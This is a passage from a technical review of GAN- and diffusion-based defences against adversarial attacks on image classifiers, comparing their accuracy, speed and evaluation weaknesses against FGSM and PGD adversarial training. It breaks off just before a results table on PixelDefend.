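The FGSM budgets were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet, and the target classifier differed between some of the attacks. The generators were trained only on FGSM examples but also worked against the other two attacks. Those two attacks are designed to find minimal perturbations, so a generator only has to undo a little of the change. The generators did worse on perturbations larger than those in training, and raising ε from 0.3 to 0.4 on MNIST increased the error from 2.8% to 21.0%.

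All these attacks targeted the classifier alone, so the results show how well APE-GAN repairs images when the attacker does not know about it. A later result under the same condition was much weaker. In *A Robust Neural Network against Adversarial Attacks*, Barr (2025) used APE-GAN with a different MNIST classifier, and accuracy under DeepFool rose from 25.6% to only 60.3%. Barr averaged over several perturbation strengths, which may account for part of the difference. He also calls the method adversarial training, but in Shen and colleagues' version the classifier does not train on the adversarial examples.

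An operator can combine the two defences by placing the cleaner in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Shen and colleagues found that this reduced the classifier's error on CIFAR-10 from 72.6% to 26.5% against a two-step version of FGSM with steps of 0.1. Against ordinary FGSM at ε = 0.1, it raised the error from 12.2% to 23.7%, so a cleaner can increase the error if the classifier already handles the attack well.

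Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, timed the two approaches on the same NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. Their one-pass cleaner, a larger GAN trained on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples together, took 2.1 milliseconds for an MNIST image and 3.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. Defense-GAN took 2,450 and 3,750 milliseconds. The one-pass cleaner was therefore more than a thousand times faster, which is about what one would expect from replacing a long search with one pass. Defense-GAN's times depend on L and R, so these results do not show that the newer GPU is slower than the TITAN X.

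The accuracy of this cleaner needs more caution than its speed. The CIFAR-10 classifier got 89.6% of clean images right, but 94.6% of FGSM examples after cleaning. Attacking and then cleaning the images should not make the classifier more accurate than it was on the originals. Label leaking could explain the increase. An FGSM perturbation depends on the true label, so a generator trained on many of them could learn to strengthen the features of the right class. If so, part of the accuracy comes from label information that the attack unintentionally added to the images.

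### Throughput with a small purifier

Even one small extra network can slow a fast classifier considerably. Pang, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Diversity-enhanced reconstruction as plug-in defenders against adversarial perturbations*, using CIFAR-10, an NVIDIA RTX 3050 OEM GPU and an Intel Core i7-13700 processor. Their defence, DeR, passes each image through two small networks that rebuild it in slightly different ways, then averages the classifier's outputs for the two versions. They did not test a GAN or a diffusion model, but one of the alternatives to DeR they tested, HGD, is a one-pass denoiser, so it gives some idea of how much a cleaner like APE-GAN would slow classification.

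| Images per second, one at a time | No defence | HGD | DeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 203 | 97 | 88 |
| VGG-11 | 792 | 180 | 261 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 301 | 145 | 136 |

HGD adds roughly 4 to 5 milliseconds per image with each classifier, which cuts throughput by about half for the slower ones and by 77% for VGG-11, the fastest. DeR's memory use was modest, rising from 149.4 to 153.1 MB with the WideResNet.

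Pang and colleagues also report much higher throughput for batches of 128 images: 38,814 images per second for the undefended WideResNet and 23,176 with DeR. These figures are hard to believe because they imply that the undefended network took 3.3 milliseconds for the whole batch, the same as for a single image. The timer may have stopped after the CPU sent the work to the GPU but before the GPU finished it. The figures for single images are more plausible, though the same problem could affect them.

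### From GANs to diffusion models

A GAN purifier that searches for the nearest output can only return images that its generator can produce. Generators can reproduce handwritten digits well enough for this, but photographs are much harder. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Defense-GAN achieved 9.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, blame the weakness of earlier purifiers partly on GANs that miss some of the variety in the data, and propose a diffusion model instead.

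A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. To generate a new picture it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, starts partway through this process, from a noisy version of the incoming image:

1. The code mixes the image x′ with noise, giving √s · x′ + √(1 − s) · ξ, where ξ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers and s is between 0 and 1.
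2. The diffusion model removes the noise over many small steps.
3. The classifier labels the result.

The model does not search for a matching z, since the noisy image already contains the broad outline of the picture. It fills in the detail that the noise has covered, and this detail should resemble that of clean images.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and s = 0.9. A perturbation of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale is then about 0.06 per pixel after mixing, while the noise is typically about 0.32. Although the noise is five times as large, it does not hide the perturbation by itself, because random changes mostly cancel when a model adds up many pixels and aligned changes do not, as in the linear example with FGSM. For a linear classifier with equal-sized weights on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation would still shift the score by about ten times the typical effect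 of the noise. Most of the protection must therefore come from the denoising, which has to replace the perturbation with ordinary detail instead of restoring it.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. More noise therefore removes more of the attack, but also more of the image. They bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound explains why too much noise is harmful, but it is never smaller than the size of the perturbation, so it doesn't prove that purification removes any of the attack.

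Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the purified image can look entirely natural and still belong to the wrong class. They illustrate this with data in two clusters, at +1 and −1. A point that starts at +1 lands in the wrong cluster if the noise carries it below zero. This happens about 2% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% when it is 1, and 31% when it is 2. Images have many more dimensions, so they can tolerate more noise, but with enough noise the same thing happens.

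Diffusion models replaced GANs for cleaning inputs because they handle photographs much better. Nie and colleagues reported that cleaning with a diffusion model gave up to 5.44 percentage points more accuracy under AutoAttack than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points more on ImageNet. However, Nguyen and colleagues warn that the approximate gradients in that evaluation can overstate robustness.

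### The time that denoising takes

Diffusion made input cleaning slow again after one-pass cleaners had sped it up, because the denoising steps have to run one after another. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes the computation as growing linearly with the number of steps. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) gives times for one CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA V100, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. The image took 0.006 seconds without purification and 8.648 seconds, more than 1,400 times as long, with DiffPure at the highest noise level tested.

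Nguyen and colleagues timed several diffusion purifiers on ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, using one NVIDIA H100:

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per image | GPU-hours per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 | 1,147 |
| Lee and Kim's method, one run | 200 | 15.88 | 4,411 |
| Lee and Kim's method, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 | 13,050 |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 | 300 |

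The last column assumes that batching saves no time. These pictures have about 250 times as many values as an MNIST digit and the H100 is a far newer GPU than the TITAN X, so the times are weak evidence about whether diffusion is more efficient than Defense-GAN's search. But a purifier for realistic images still needed a second or more per prediction on a data-centre GPU.

NADD, Nguyen and colleagues' method, is faster than DiffPure almost entirely because it takes fewer steps, as each step takes about 40 milliseconds in both. NADD also adds more noise than earlier purifiers, which would normally destroy too much of the image. To prevent this, it pulls the image towards a target while removing the noise. The target is a random point near the input but at least a minimum distance from it.

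The minimum distance addresses the problem Defense-GAN has with long searches. An earlier diffusion purifier steered its output directly towards the input, which, according to Nguyen and colleagues, could rebuild the perturbation along with the picture. NADD also switches off the pull towards the input for the final steps, when the fine detail is forming. Any purifier guided by the attacked image needs a limit on how closely its output follows that image, and in Defense-GAN this is set through L.

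Distillation reduces the number of steps further. It trains a model to turn a noisy image into a clean one in one or a few steps. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, apply this to purification by training on noisy images that also contain an adversarial perturbation, so that the model learns to remove both. Their method takes about 0.2 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with about 0.8 for OSCP, the distilled purifier from *Instant Adversarial Purification*, and about 53 for DiffPure. Their timing table does not name a GPU, and DiffPure took 4.13 seconds on Nguyen and colleagues' H100, so the two sets of times are clearly not comparable. The speed-up of about 265 times over DiffPure within Huang and colleagues' tests is more informative than the 0.2 seconds.

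Purifiers such as Defense-GAN and DiffPure are attractive partly because they train without adversarial examples. The faster method, DBLP, trains on PGD perturbations made against a particular ResNet-50, so its developer has to choose an attack and a classifier in advance. It still improved accuracy for five other architectures.

Distillation also leaves the deployed model very large. DBLP uses Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model whose denoising network has roughly 860 million weights, while a ResNet-50 classifier has about 25 million. Protecting a ResNet-50 this way requires storing and running a purifier more than thirty times its size, even if each image passes through the purifier only once.

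## GAN defences that change only the training

In generator-based training, a generator learns to produce perturbations that fool the classifier, while the classifier learns to resist them. The developer deletes the generator after training, whereas a purifier has to stay in the deployed model. The deployed classifier is therefore no larger or slower than one trained with FGSM, however much computation its training took.

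### A network in place of the gradient attack

FGSM uses a fixed rule, the sign function, to turn a gradient into a perturbation. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) replaces this rule with a generator network that learns to turn the gradient of the classifier's loss at each image into a perturbation. Training alternates between updating the generator to make its perturbations more damaging and updating the classifier to reduce its errors on both clean and perturbed images.

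Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, point out that these updates follow related but different objectives, so the method does not solve a single min-max problem. The generator's input also depends on the classifier's weights. Because the generator is smooth, an exact update of the classifier would have to differentiate a gradient, the same operation that makes GradAlign slow. FGSM training avoids this because no useful gradient passes through the sign function.

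Wang and Yu give their generator G only the image. Its last layer is a tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, so the perturbation εG(x) always stays within the ℓ∞ budget. With θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's, the objective is

min_θ max_φ  Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + εG_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

They set λ = 1, which weights clean and perturbed images equally, like the mixed loss in FGSM training with α = 0.5. The classifier takes the place of the discriminator in an ordinary GAN. For each batch, the training code does the following:

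1. It holds the classifier fixed and takes five gradient steps on φ, all on the same batch, to raise the loss on the perturbed images.
2. It holds the generator fixed and takes one step on θ to lower the whole objective plus a small penalty.

With only one generator step, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. On MNIST, Wang and Yu repeated the first stage five times, so the generator took 25 steps for each classifier step. The penalty is proportional to the squared length of the objective's gradient with respect to φ. Without the penalty, a classifier update could leave the generator an easy way to raise the loss again, and training would zigzag.

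PGD solves a new maximisation problem for each image, but the generator has to use one set of weights for all of them. It can therefore do no better than the worst perturbation for each image:

Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + εG_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖∞≤ε} L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

Training lowers the left-hand side but may leave the right-hand side high, a weakness that FGSM training shares. Wang and Yu accept this weakness because they are mainly concerned with black-box attackers, who cannot compute the worst perturbation either.

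### The size of the discarded network

Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 generator contains six residual blocks with 256 filters of size 3 × 3. If each block has two convolutions, these blocks alone have

6 × 2 × 9 × 256 × 256 ≈ 7.1 million

weights. The classifier, a narrow ResNet, has about 0.27 million by the same kind of count. The developer would therefore discard a network about 26 times as large as the one that goes into use.

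Training the generator therefore takes a lot of computation. Its blocks work on an 8 × 8 grid, so one pass takes about 450 million multiplications, compared with about 41 million for the classifier. Five generator steps need about as much arithmetic as 60 forward and backward passes through the classifier, while ten-step PGD training needs only 11 such passes. A generator saves computation only if it is small or needs few updates.

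*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) uses a lightweight generator that turns a random vector into a perturbation in a single step, without any gradient from the classifier. However, *HQMSGAN* (Stanly, Selvaraj and Paul, 2026) notes that this method was less robust under PGD than the best methods and took longer to train on some datasets.

### What the generator misses

Wang and Yu tested a standard and a ten-times-wider ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/256:

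| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 91.6 | 57.3 | 1.3 |
| Standard width, PGD training | 75.3 | 47.6 | 41.2 |
| Standard width, generator-based training | 91.1 | 72.8 | 44.3 |
| Wide, ordinary training | 94.7 | 62.4 | 1.1 |
| Wide, PGD training | 83.5 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| Wide, generator-based training | 91.3 | 73.8 | 49.6 |

Generator-based training kept clean accuracy much higher than PGD training did. Against PGD attacks, its accuracy was slightly higher than that of PGD training at standard width but more than 10 points lower on the wide network. The standard network was probably too small to benefit fully from PGD training, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on capacity.

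Transferred attacks gave no sign of the gradient masking that occurs in FGSM-trained networks. The generator-trained network had 66.7% accuracy on PGD examples made on a second generator-trained network of standard width, compared with 44.3% on PGD examples made with its own gradients.

A more revealing test was to train new generators against the finished classifiers. A new wide generator cut the generator-trained classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 53.7%, but the PGD-trained classifier's only from 75.3% to 71.3%. Generator-based training had not made the classifier fully resistant even to other generators, presumably because it had learned to resist the perturbations used in training and a new generator could find others.

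The generator's design mattered little. Wang and Yu also tried generators that received only random numbers or only the class label. The label-only generator amounts to ten fixed patterns, one for each class, yet training against it gave 37.7% accuracy under PGD, while the other designs in that experiment gave between 33% and 35%. The wide image-based generator scored 33.4% in this experiment but 44.3% in the main one. Wang and Yu suspect that step sizes and the number of updates matter more than the generator's architecture, which would fit this gap.

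### Giving the generator a gradient

Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training*, found that the generator's input does matter if it can include a gradient. They trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier against two generators at once, with a budget of 16/255, and compared four inputs:

- the image
- the image and random noise
- the sign of the loss gradient
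- the image and the sign of the gradient.

Without gradient information, accuracy under PGD was above 40% at a test budget of 4/255 but only 10% to 20% at 16/255. With the gradient sign, it was higher at every budget and just over 20% at 16/255. However, the four classifiers got only 65% to 80% of clean images right, compared with over 81% for an undefended one.

The gradient sign alone gave about the best balance. With that input and a wider generator, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 57.4% at 4/255, 45.6% at 8/255 and 23.7% at 16/255. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered these figures by at most 0.4 points, so the attack's failures were not due to too few steps.

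Extending training from 100 to 300 epochs slightly raised accuracy under FGSM but lowered accuracy under PGD, most clearly at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the generator had overfitted to the one-step direction it received as input. If so, this is a milder form of the failure in FGSM training. On the one image they examined in detail, the generator's perturbation was stronger than FGSM's but weaker than PGD's.

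Zhao and colleagues count at most five backpropagations per training step, two to compute the gradient signs and three to update the classifier and the two generators. Training with K-step PGD needs K + 1, so the generators save computation once K is above 4. The actual saving is smaller than this count suggests, because the count treats all backpropagations as equal, while the layer sizes they list give about 1.7 million weights for each of the original, narrower generators and about 1.2 million for the classifier. They do not report running times.

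Zhao and colleagues also trained generators under an ℓ2 budget by scaling every output to length ε. The resulting classifier had 68.7% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 64/255, but only 22.0% when its own generator attacked it with the same budget, so PGD had missed most of the adversarial examples. They also report that generator-based training beat PGD training under ℓ2, with about 60% accuracy compared with 40% at 128/255, but this is weak evidence because they measured it with PGD too.

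### GanDef and the classifier's scores

A GAN can also help without producing any images. In *GanDef*, by Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019), PGD supplies the adversarial examples, and a discriminator estimates from the classifier's raw class scores whether an image is clean or attacked. The classifier learns to label images correctly while making that estimate harder:

min_C max_D  (classification loss of C) − γ · (loss of D).

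With γ = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. The code updates the discriminator one or more times with the classifier fixed, then updates the classifier once with the discriminator fixed. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the scores do not show whether the input was attacked. Liu and colleagues argue that an optimal classifier would then rely only on features that the perturbation does not change.

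Removing the trace is not enough to make a classifier robust. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and an attack gives every cat the scores of a typical dog and every dog the scores of a typical cat. The discriminator cannot detect the attack because the overall distribution of scores is unchanged, even though every classification is wrong. The classification loss has to prevent this.

Accuracy fluctuated heavily in early training runs. Liu and colleagues fixed this by applying the classifier's penalty only to attacked images. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, the results were:

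| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.7 | 18.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| PGD examples only | 82.1 | 56.2 | 51.5 | 48.3 |
| Clean and PGD examples | 83.7 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 43.5 |
| GanDef | 84.1 | 54.1 | 49.2 | 45.6 |
| GanDef-Comb | 64.0 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 73.6 |

GanDef trains on clean and PGD examples, so the third row is the closest comparison. The discriminator raised accuracy under attack by about two points. Leaving out the clean images raised it more, without a discriminator, but reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 points.

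The GanDef-Comb variant keeps the discriminator at prediction time to catch attacks that the classifier gets wrong. This makes the deployed model larger, although the discriminator takes only ten numbers per image as input and could be very small.

GanDef-Comb's high scores are not robust accuracy in the usual sense, because accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images when an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. GanDef-Comb scores 64.0% on clean images and 73.6% under 20-step PGD, apparently because a flagged image counts as correct if it was attacked and as an error if it was clean. By this measure, it beats training on PGD examples alone only if more than 41.7% of incoming images are attacks.

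### Rob-GAN: more images to attack

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019) uses a generator to make new images instead of perturbations. Liu and Hsieh noticed that adversarial training works much better on training images than on new ones. As training went on, the loss gradient stayed small around the training images but kept growing around the test images. A generator can supply unlimited new images, each with a label, because it takes the intended class as an input.

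The method starts with a three-way contest:

1. PGD perturbs a batch of real images.
2. The discriminator learns to distinguish these from generated images and to classify the real ones.
3. The generator learns to make images that pass as real and that the discriminator assigns to the intended class.

In the GAN that Liu and Hsieh adapted, the discriminator also had to classify generated images, including bad ones that resemble no class. They removed this task because it gave the discriminator uninformative gradients.

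The discriminator then becomes the classifier. In a final round of fine-tuning, PGD attacks both real and generated images, and the network trains only to classify them:

(loss on attacked real images) + λ · (loss on attacked generated images).

After training, the developer can discard the generator and the part of the discriminator that separates real images from generated ones. Training needs more computation than PGD training because it uses a generator in addition to the multi-step attack.

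Liu and Hsieh report that this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29.6% to 36.4% under a strong attack. They scaled pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles every budget. On the usual scale, their more detailed results are:

| PGD budget | None | 2.6/255 | 5.1/255 | 10.2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (%) | 81.5 | 69.2 | 53.7 | 23.6 |
| Rob-GAN (%) | 81.1 | 70.4 | 57.4 | 30.3 |

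The 29.6% and 36.4% figures would fit a budget of about 9/255. The gain grew from about 1 point at the smallest budget to nearly 7 at the largest, and clean accuracy hardly changed. On 143 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, clean accuracy rose from 20.1% to 32.4%, and accuracy under the strongest attack listed rose from 8.3% to 13.7%. Fine-tuning accounted for a large part of the final accuracy, so some of the gain over PGD training may come from the extra training rather than the generated images. Liu and Hsieh tested only PGD and expected other gradient attacks to give the same result.

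### ATGAN and HQMSGAN keep their generators

Some defences have names or descriptions that suggest a training method but need their generator for every prediction. ATGAN, from Wang, Jin and colleagues' *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (2021), passes each image through a generator and classifies the result. Unlike APE-GAN, it trains on PGD examples made against the generator and classifier together, so that misleading gradients from the generator do not weaken the attack.

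Wang and colleagues tested ATGAN only with PGD. On SVHN, with a budget of 8/255 in training and testing, ATGAN's accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 57.9% for an adversarially trained classifier without the generator. A 1,000-step attack reduced ATGAN's accuracy to 64.2%. At every test budget on CIFAR-10, ATGAN did worse than a plain ResNet-18 when both had trained at 8/255, but better when both had trained at 2/255.

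The advantage at 2/255 comes with implausible accuracy figures. The ResNet-18 trained at 2/255 supposedly kept 60.4% accuracy at 8/255 and 54.4% at 14/255, whereas Mądry and colleagues' wide network, trained at 8/255, kept only 45.8% at 8/255. The attack probably failed against the networks trained at 2/255. Wang and colleagues checked for gradient masking only in the version trained at 8/255, where PGD with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.7%.

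HQMSGAN, from October 2026, is also a purifier, although Stanly and colleagues describe it as adversarial training. Its generator compresses an image, passes the result through a simulated quantum circuit of four to eight qubits, and rebuilds the image. A separate classifier then labels it. They tested four attacks:

- FGSM
- the basic iterative method
- a version of the basic iterative method with momentum
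- ten-step PGD.

All four used the gradients of the classifier alone, so none took the purifier into account.

Even so, the improvement was small. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the generator raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the attack. Under PGD it rose from 69.4% to 71.9%. In a separate comparison at ε = 0.2, the generator reduced accuracy under the basic iterative method from 80.2% to 53.1%. Replacing the quantum circuit with ordinary layers lowered the gain under PGD from 2.6 points to 1.8, so the circuit contributed little.

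The attacks also seem to have been unusually weak. An undefended MNIST classifier kept 69.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.3, whereas Wang and Yu's had 0.0% with the same budget and number of steps. The stated settings do not fully explain the results either. Average accuracy under the basic iterative method fell from 83% to 71% when the budget rose to 0.5, but ten steps of 0.03 can move a pixel by at most 0.3, so the increase should have made no difference.

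### Generated images as training data

Rob-GAN trains its generator and classifier together. Developers can also train a generative model first, use it to generate a large set of labelled images, and then run ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model relied on generated images.

Extra images help because learning to resist attacks needs significantly more data than learning to classify clean images, according to theoretical work by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that Wang and colleagues cite. Later studies found that unlabelled images can make up much of the difference. A generative model can supply extra images when no more real ones are available, although everything it produces derives from the images it trained on.

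Generated images may bias estimates of robustness if a developer also tests on them, because they tend to lack some of the variety in real data. Suppose a classifier withstands an attack on 70% of typical images and 20% of unusual ones. If a fifth of real images are unusual, its robust accuracy on real images is 60%. If only one generated image in twenty is unusual, its robust accuracy on generated images is 67.5%. A developer who sets aside part of a generated dataset to choose a checkpoint could make this mistake without noticing.

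Testing on real images avoids the problem, as long as the generative model did not train on them. Otherwise, the classifier could train on generated near-copies of the test images, and the test would no longer measure performance on new data.

One defence can also look better than another only because it was trained on generated data. Bartoldson and colleagues' model is far more accurate under AutoAttack than any in the FastAT Benchmark, which excludes generated data, but the gap reflects differences in data, model size and computation as well as training method.

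## FGSM training and GAN defences compared, attack by attack

Whether FGSM training or a GAN defence looks better depends largely on the attack. The Defense-GAN study compares the two directly. Defense-GAN does much better when the attacker computes gradients on the defended model, but FGSM training often does better when the attacker transfers examples from another network.

### White-box attacks on MNIST

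Samangouei and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who knows the weights of both the classifier and the defence, and the random vectors where Defense-GAN starts its search. They compared four classifiers, A to D. Both FGSM attacks had a budget of ε = 0.3, and the Carlini-Wagner attack had no fixed budget.

| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 99.7 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
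| FGSM: no defence | 21.7 | 2.2 | 33.1 | 3.8 |
| FGSM: FGSM training | 65.1 | 6.0 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| FGSM: Defense-GAN | 98.8 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| Randomised FGSM: no defence | 17.9 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Randomised FGSM: FGSM training | 77.4 | 13.8 | 90.7 | 53.9 |
| Randomised FGSM: Defense-GAN | 98.8 | 94.4 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner: no defence | 14.1 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner: FGSM training | 7.7 | 28.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
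| Carlini-Wagner: Defense-GAN | 98.9 | 91.6 | 98.9 | 98.3 |

Defense-GAN was more accurate than FGSM training in every comparison here. It was also more accurate in all four comparisons on Fashion-MNIST under the FGSM attack, with 62.9% to 89.6% accuracy, compared with 13.6% to 80.4% for FGSM training.

But the FGSM-trained classifiers were a weak baseline. Classifier B got only 6.0% right under the attack it had trained on, so its training had evidently failed. The other three scored 65% to 79%, while Goodfellow and colleagues' original FGSM-trained network had reached 82.1% at the slightly smaller budget of 0.25. The study also left out multi-step training. Mądry and colleagues had already used PGD to train an MNIST network that kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under a much stronger attack, so including such a network would probably have narrowed the gap considerably.

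Samangouei and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 100 steps with c fixed at 100, whereas the original attack searches for a good c and can take thousands of steps. Their version left undefended classifiers with up to 14.1% accuracy, although a full-strength attack usually fools an undefended network on almost every image. A large c also puts much more weight on causing an error than on keeping the perturbation small, and nothing limited the perturbation to the size used in FGSM training. FGSM training clearly gave little protection against this attack, but the scores don't measure its robustness under any stated limit on perturbation size.

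Samangouei and colleagues argue that the long search protects Defense-GAN from white-box attackers. Their evidence is that classifier A's accuracy under FGSM rose from 94.7% with a 25-step search to 98.8% with 200 steps. But a 25-step search also lowered another classifier's *clean* accuracy by about 6 points, so poor reconstruction could explain the whole difference.

### White-box attacks on faces

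The same study tested gender classification on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 face photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Defense-GAN used 200 search steps but only two random starts.

| Accuracy on CelebA (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 96.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| FGSM: FGSM training | 12.3 | 23.5 | 11.3 | 77.6 |
| FGSM: Defense-GAN | 92.6 | 91.4 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
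| Randomised FGSM: FGSM training | 7.0 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 69.6 |
| Randomised FGSM: Defense-GAN | 92.8 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 91.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner: FGSM training | 56.9 | 7.3 | 26.4 | 50.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner: Defense-GAN | 82.1 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 77.4 |

The task has only two answers, so a classifier that always gave the more common one would score at least 50% under any attack. FGSM training scored less than that in eight of the twelve tests. The large perturbation budget is probably one reason. Single-step training becomes unreliable as the budget grows, and the budget of 0.3 is about 77 on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly ten times the 8/255 used in most CIFAR-10 experiments. These results are therefore weak evidence of how Defense-GAN compares with FGSM training that works.

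Defense-GAN was less reliable on faces than on digits. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, its accuracy on faces was 14 to 20 percentage points below the undefended classifiers' clean accuracy, compared with at most 5 points below on MNIST.

### Transferred FGSM examples

In the black-box tests, the attacker knew neither the classifier's weights nor the defence, so they trained a substitute network, B or E, generated FGSM examples on it at ε = 0.3, and used those examples against the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 and another set on examples at ε = 0.15. The Defense-GAN figures below are for classifiers trained on its reconstructions.

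| Classifier / substitute | MNIST: Defense-GAN (%) | MNIST: trained at 0.3 (%) | MNIST: trained at 0.15 (%) | Fashion: Defense-GAN (%) | Fashion: trained at 0.3 (%) | Fashion: trained at 0.15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / B | 93.1 | 96.5 | 62.2 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| A / E | 91.4 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 47.9 | 69.5 | 56.4 |
| B / B | 90.6 | 20.9 | 34.4 | 49.4 | 31.8 | 35.6 |
| B / E | 88.4 | 11.2 | 33.5 | 37.2 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
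| C / B | 93.6 | 98.3 | 92.1 | 52.9 | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| C / E | 92.2 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 48.7 | 75.0 | 66.6 |
| D / B | 92.7 | 76.7 | 85.1 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| D / E | 91.6 | 76.8 | 71.3 | 40.1 | 50.9 | 49.6 |

With the matching budget, FGSM training won four of the eight pairings on MNIST and six of the eight on Fashion-MNIST. Both of its losses on Fashion-MNIST were with classifier B. On MNIST, FGSM training reduced B's accuracy against substitute B from 28.2% to 20.9%. Without B, the averages on MNIST are close, at 92.4% for Defense-GAN and 90.6% for FGSM training. On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM training leads by 68.2% to 51.0%.

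This test suits FGSM training because the attack has the same form and strength as the training examples. The FGSM-trained classifiers were trained on labelled images with this much noise, while Defense-GAN's generator was trained only on clean images. Samangouei and colleagues similarly argue that FGSM training fits only FGSM attacks, while Defense-GAN assumes no particular attack.

### Training with the wrong budget

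Training at 0.15 instead of 0.3 had very uneven effects. Classifier A's accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.5% to 62.2% against substitute B, slightly below the 63.4% it had with no defence. Against substitute E, it fell by only 3.4 points. Training at 0.15 gave higher accuracy in five of the sixteen pairings, mostly with classifier B.

The average over all eight pairings barely changed on MNIST (71.9% to 71.2%) and fell from 58.4% to 53.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Classifiers trained with the wrong budget still beat Defense-GAN in six of eight pairings on Fashion-MNIST, but in only two on MNIST. A developer who underestimates the attacker's budget therefore risks a large loss in some cases. Defense-GAN needs no training budget, but its search length and number of starts need tuning.

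### White-box attacks that do less damage than black-box ones

Defense-GAN's white-box and black-box results are hard to reconcile. It did better under white-box FGSM than under the transferred black-box attacks with all four classifiers on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, classifier A kept 87.9% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 58.6% and 47.9% under the two transferred attacks, with the same budget and search settings. A white-box attacker should do at least as much damage as a black-box one, because anyone who knows the weights can still train a substitute and transfer examples from it.

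Higher accuracy under white-box attacks than under transferred ones is a sign of gradient masking. MagNet, which purifies images with an autoencoder, shows the expected order on MNIST, with 46% to 76% accuracy under transferred FGSM and only 8% to 19% under white-box FGSM. It cleans an image in a single pass, which is easy to backpropagate through.

A fairer comparison takes each defence's lowest score under any of the three FGSM tests (one white-box and two transferred), with training at 0.3:

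| Lowest accuracy under FGSM (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: Defense-GAN | 91.4 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| MNIST: FGSM training | 65.1 | 6.0 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST: Defense-GAN | 47.9 | 37.2 | 48.7 | 40.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST: FGSM training | 69.5 | 13.6 | 75.0 | 50.9 |

Defense-GAN still leads on digits, but FGSM training now leads on clothing for every classifier except B. Both rows are upper bounds on robustness, because FGSM training can fail completely against PGD, and later attacks designed for Defense-GAN reduced its accuracy far more than the attacks shown here.

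### Purifiers and multi-step training

Comparisons that include multi-step training are more informative. Two of them involve purifiers that are not GANs but do the same job. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Their purifier goes through the image in order and changes each pixel value to the most probable one within a set distance of the original. On CIFAR-10 that distance was 16 brightness levels, and the results for a ResNet attacked at ε = 8/255 were:

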